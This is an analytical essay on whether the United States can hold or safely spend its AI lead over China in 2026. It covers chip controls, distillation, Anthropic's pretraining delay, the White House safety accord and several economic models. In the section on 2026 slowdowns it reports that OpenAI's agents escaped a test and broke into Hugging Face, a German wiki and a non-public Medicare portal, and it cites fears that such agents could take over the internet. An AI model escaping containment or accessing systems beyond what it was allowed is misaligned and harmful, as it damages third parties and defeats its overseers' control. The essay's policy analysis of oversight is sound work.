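In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by 2028. This would depend mainly on the United States and its allies stopping Chinese laboratories from evading chip controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it would benefit commercially from both measures. Its figures on compute are nonetheless sound, and Epoch AI's independent estimates agree with them. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it derived the length of the lead from an advantage in compute.

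A rough calculation with Gan's model suggests that the chip condition alone would achieve little of this. If Chinese laboratories lost every rented and smuggled chip, they would have about half as much compute by ChinaTalk's figures, and their own research would slow by about 30% under the square-root rule. The six-month lag in the earlier example would settle at only about 6.5 months, because the laboratories would have more to copy. Diffusion would also have to slow by almost half for the lag to reach 12 months, and by almost three-quarters for it to reach 24. Stopping distillation might slow diffusion by half if distillation is as central as the American security agencies believe, but probably not by three-quarters, since followers could still learn from products, papers and people. The calculation may understate the effect of chip controls, because copying also takes compute.

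The rule on renting took effect only about 25 months before the end of 2028, which also leaves little time for the lag to grow. If the lag was seven months at that point, Chinese models would have to make only 20 months' worth of American progress in those 25 months for it to reach 12 months, and only eight months' worth for it to reach 24. A 24-month lag would require much more than Moonshot's expected delays, and it is far longer than the lag of up to nine months that the November forecast considered possible.

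A lead of about a year by the end of 2028 is therefore plausible if both measures work and governments enforce them consistently, which they have not done since 2022. A two-year lead is very unlikely. Chip controls could still allow a longer pause. In the calculation with Gan's model, losing the rented and smuggled chips adds only half a month to the lag but raises the catch-up time after an American halt from 12 months to about 15.

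## What happens when the leader slows down

Chip controls lengthen the pause a leader could take, and Amodei defended them for this reason in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. Opponents of American safety laws said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. Amodei called this "absolutely correct" and proposed that the country first build a larger lead. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making sure its systems were safe. If the two countries were level, he expected both to keep developing AI unless somebody produced very strong evidence of danger.

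The two-year lead never came. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's more recent estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He had suggested using a quarter of the lead, which would be about six weeks to three months.

His example also assumes that each month of caution shortens the lead by a month. But a follower that mostly copies will slow down too, as the essay *America First* argues, so caution will shorten the lead by less. In the worked example based on Gan's model, where the leader starts at 100 points and the follower at 88, a six-month halt would then leave the leader almost 4 points ahead instead of level with the follower.

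Losing two-thirds of the gap is still a serious setback for the leader. The follower continues its own research and still has old discoveries to copy. If the leader then needed a second halt, the follower would catch up in six months instead of 12. The leader could recover half of the lost ground in about five months by returning to full speed, because a close follower has less to copy. But a leader that slowed down because its systems were becoming dangerous may not want to return to full speed between pauses.

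### How American laboratories slowed down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. That summer, AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Parrack, they also turned a German software wiki into a message board and entered a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

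OpenAI's first slowdown was therefore involuntary. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release cost it weeks to months.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down deliberately. He said that AI had been speeding up its own development considerably since about the summer, and he feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but by 2026 he thought researchers could use the extra time well. Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace, and employees of leading laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to.

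Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a company easier to check but does not slow it down.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord asks each to set up four layers of control, which Gan summarises:

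- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The companies acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the controls into law later, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

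Anthropic went further in November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused model launches. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei proposed a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

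### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of progress

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic continued its research outside pretraining, and its staff could still run experiments and use existing models to help them.

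In the worked example, a three-day delay would shrink the leader's 12-point lead by 0.2 points, and a complete six-week halt would shrink it by about 2.5 points. The United States would lose even less ground if OpenAI stayed at the frontier in the meantime. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its models' parameters from theft and to improve their alignment. If better security permanently reduced Chinese copying by 2%, the lead would eventually grow by more than the delay had reduced it.

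A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but evaluators inside the company could, which is a good reason to have them in place before relying on promises about speed. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

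The waiting periods should have larger effects, if companies keep them up.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from the same model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait applies to each generation of AI models in turn.

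If China did not slow down, a four-week delay would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up half or more. For a country adopting the longer delay alone, it would matter a great deal how much of China's progress depends on copying.

A waiting period could also help followers if a company sold the new model before the wait ended. Chinese engineers could then use the model for research while its developer could not. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a 14-day wait would usually end before a model went on sale. A 90-day wait might not, so it would probably have to cover sales as well.

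### Slower research, slower release and withheld access

A company can slow its research, keep researching but release nothing, or announce a new model and let only a few customers use it. The 14-day wait slows research. Anthropic's pause in launches slows release, as did OpenAI's cancelled release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld access from the public.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that delay, before Claude came out in March 2023, so Anthropic's restraint did not keep the technology from the public for long.

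In the worked example, the three measures affect a follower differently over six months. For the third row of the table, we assume that the follower learns only from released models. For the last row, we assume that half of its copying requires access to the leader's models and half comes from knowing what works.

| What the leader does for six months | Leader's best model | Follower's best model | Gap |
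|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 112 | 100 | 12 |
| Stops research | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Keeps researching, releases nothing | 112 | 96 | 16 |
| Announces new models, withholds access | 112 | 96 | 16 |

All three measures slow the follower's progress from 12 points in six months to about 8. But the gap shrinks if the leader stops research and grows if the leader continues research but keeps its results to itself. After a year, the follower would be 24 points behind a leader that released nothing and 19 behind one that announced its models, since the follower could still learn from the announcements which ideas were worth pursuing.

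So a government that fears falling behind China has the least strategic reason to object to slower release, although a company that sells nothing new earns less to spend on chips. Slower release also does little to reduce the danger that worried Amodei in September, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. Only slower research gives safety researchers more time before more dangerous systems exist.

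The table also assumes that nothing leaks. If spies or departing employees take the leader's unreleased work to China, the third row becomes more like the first. China would then move faster, and neither country's public would know how capable the secret models were.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can slow its AI research without losing its lead, through measures such as a cap on research compute. Companies would still sell and use AI as widely as before. Parrack argues that the American lead of a few months in research matters less than the country's advantage of about nine to one in compute, which would take China years to match.

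The leader may also lose less time by slowing down than it expects, because rushing can itself cause delays. OpenAI's rush ended in halted training runs and an unsold model. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the leader might lose no time. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one company, and nobody knows whether a slower OpenAI would have avoided the same mistakes.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, which fits the rule that Gan uses. By the same rule, the American laboratory could cut its research compute to about 29% of its current level and still match the speed of the Chinese laboratory's own research.

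Gan's main example allows a much deeper cut, to under 2%, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories do very little research of their own. Both analyses conclude that the leader can slow down a lot, but their reasons are partly incompatible. If Parrack is right about research speed, the follower's own research runs at a little over half the leader's full speed. Gan's results would then imply a catch-up time of less than eight months instead of 12.

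Parrack also suggests that the United States could increase its lead by spending twice as much as China on research. That would work only if China stopped copying. Twice the compute gives about 1.4 times the research speed. If the leader in the worked example slowed to 1.4 times the speed of the follower's own research, the gap would shrink from 12 points to just over 1, and if the leader then halted completely, the follower would close it in less than three months. Parrack does warn that the lead is illusory if China can steal or distil American models, and cites a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute, to argue that laboratories are not on track to keep out a foreign government.

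The compute that the leader does not use for research can run more AI workers. With nine times China's compute, the United States could match a Chinese research effort that used half of China's total and still have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Having more AI workers helps most when the models are about equally good. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the Chrome browser in the government tests, and running more copies of it might not have changed that.

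Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail.

**China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate.** Four Chinese laboratories, each with the compute Parrack gives for a typical one, would together have about 14% more than the leading American laboratory. The national ratio of nine to one would then do little to protect an American company that had cut its research compute by two-thirds. American companies would need legal help to pool their compute too. Gan notes that even meetings to set safety standards under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. So far, though, China has spread its chips among many companies, and it would be hard to hide a sudden move to concentrate them.

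**Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** The American advantage in compute already drops from nine to one to closer to five to one if one counts the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad. By the square-root rule, that reduces the advantage in research speed from 3 times to 2.2 times. Slowing down would make the United States depend more on export controls, though it would not by itself weaken them, because the country would give up months of lead and rely on its chips to recover. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills on export controls, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

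**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** The margin of error on a single model's score can equal nearly four months of progress, so China could draw level before anyone knew for sure. An American laboratory that was three months behind but did research 1.9 times as fast could catch up in a little over three months. But Parrack's 1.9 applies to laboratories with equally capable models. If the Chinese laboratory's better AI doubled the speed of its research, the American one could no longer catch up through its own research alone. As AI's role in research grows, a country can count less on recovering a lost lead, and Amodei wants to slow down during this period.

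The first two problems are easier to foresee than the third. Parrack's case is therefore strongest for a moderate slowdown that starts soon, keeps the unused research compute ready to switch back on, and includes better security at the laboratories.

### A gift to China, or a race between American companies?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, has argued against a regulator that tests models before release. According to Fortune (2026), he predicts that models would queue for approval and that the United States would be at a disadvantage because China would not accept similar limits. Leavy's essay calling Anthropic's slowdown plan a gift to China is based on a similar fear.

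The critics are right that no law binds both countries, and a long American halt would erase most of the present lead. But that is little reason to oppose a delay that amounts to two or three days, and Sacks's example concerns release. If a tester holds up a finished model for a month, the developer can keep working on the next one, and Chinese companies have to wait a month longer to distil it. The critics' argument is stronger against limits on research, such as the proposed 60- to 90-day wait.

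American companies would have plenty of reason to hurry even without China. Gan's model of a race between three laboratories leaves out foreign rivals, yet the three still finish the last stretch of development in 18 months. Two laboratories take almost 28 months, and four or five take less than 15. Each laboratory wants the commercial prize for finishing first but bears only part of the added danger. The model shows that domestic competition alone could explain the hurry. It can't establish how much of the actual race is domestic, because Gan fits the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed.

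In the same model, one company's restraint helps only a little. Suppose a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to almost nothing. Its two rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35%, because they now have one fewer competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule bound all three companies to the same low share, the chance would fall to 6%. The starting figure of 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and many researchers would put it far lower.

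The White House accord does not change the incentive to go fast. Gan models what would happen if audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% of compute to 25%. The laboratories would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce it to 4%. Audits might still prevent accidents that this simple model leaves out.

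A company can also influence its rivals through recruiting. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz agrees that this is useful but objects that Anthropic, by staying in front, encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field.

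The autumn's events fit both of them. Within weeks of Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, five other companies had signed an accord calling for independent auditors, but none signed a limit on speed. Safety practices seem to spread more easily than slowdowns, probably because a company can accept an auditor without falling behind.

If most of the pressure is domestic, an American law could relieve much of it without China's consent. Amodei said in the 2025 interview that one law can bind all the American companies, but nothing comparable binds the United States and China. Slowing AI development also has some public support, with 55% of Americans saying it would be good in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times. A domestic law would still have to be mild or temporary enough for the United States to keep its lead.

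### A deal that leaves China in second place

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research unilaterally as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei, by contrast, wants to slow down without stopping and to keep export controls in place during any talks.

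In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) doubt that goodwill would be enough. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development and to give up throttling in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

A simple joint freeze would keep the leader ahead for as long as it lasted, which is the feature they expect China to reject. A common ceiling on research speed would be more attractive to China, since it could go on copying and the gap would close. But a deal fairer to China would also leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

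Giving up chip controls would add to that problem. More chips would speed up the follower's own research, and in Gan's model of agreements, cooperation breaks down much sooner when the follower relies less on copying. Chip controls are therefore useful as a threat but risky to trade away, unless inspectors can see how the extra chips are used.

It is also uncertain whether China would refuse second place. The official emphasis on adoption suggests that its government can tolerate being a few months behind. But accepting that position in practice is easier than signing a treaty that formalizes it, and DeepSeek's founder clearly doesn't want to follow forever. Salib and Goldstein's prediction is reasonable, but it remains a guess because the negotiation has not happened.

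### How China has responded

It is too early to tell whether Chinese laboratories will slow down too. Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November 2026, lasts until January. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so the first Chinese models that could reflect any change would probably come out well into 2027.

Even then, nobody will be able to detect the effect of this delay, because estimates of the lag are uncertain by months and Lifland puts the delay at two to three days. The United States also tightened its rules on renting chips in November, while American companies were making distillation harder. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, those measures will be more likely causes than Anthropic's six weeks. Only a much longer slowdown in research, across several American companies, would test whether the follower slows down with the leader.

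Chinese verbal reactions are not much better as evidence. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which predates Amodei's September essay, treats Anthropic's earlier talk of slowing down as part of a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. It also recounts Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in different countries to act under the same conditions. One academic commentary doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the Chinese government or Chinese companies, but it suggests that some Chinese readers will see restraint as marketing unless they can verify it.

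The two governments have made some progress on a smaller problem, the reporting of incidents. In 2025 Amodei said he understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest when Americans approached them about AI safety. His November essay welcomes the White House's steps in September, around a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't slow either country down, and the White House took those steps two months before Anthropic announced its delay, so they can't be a response to it.
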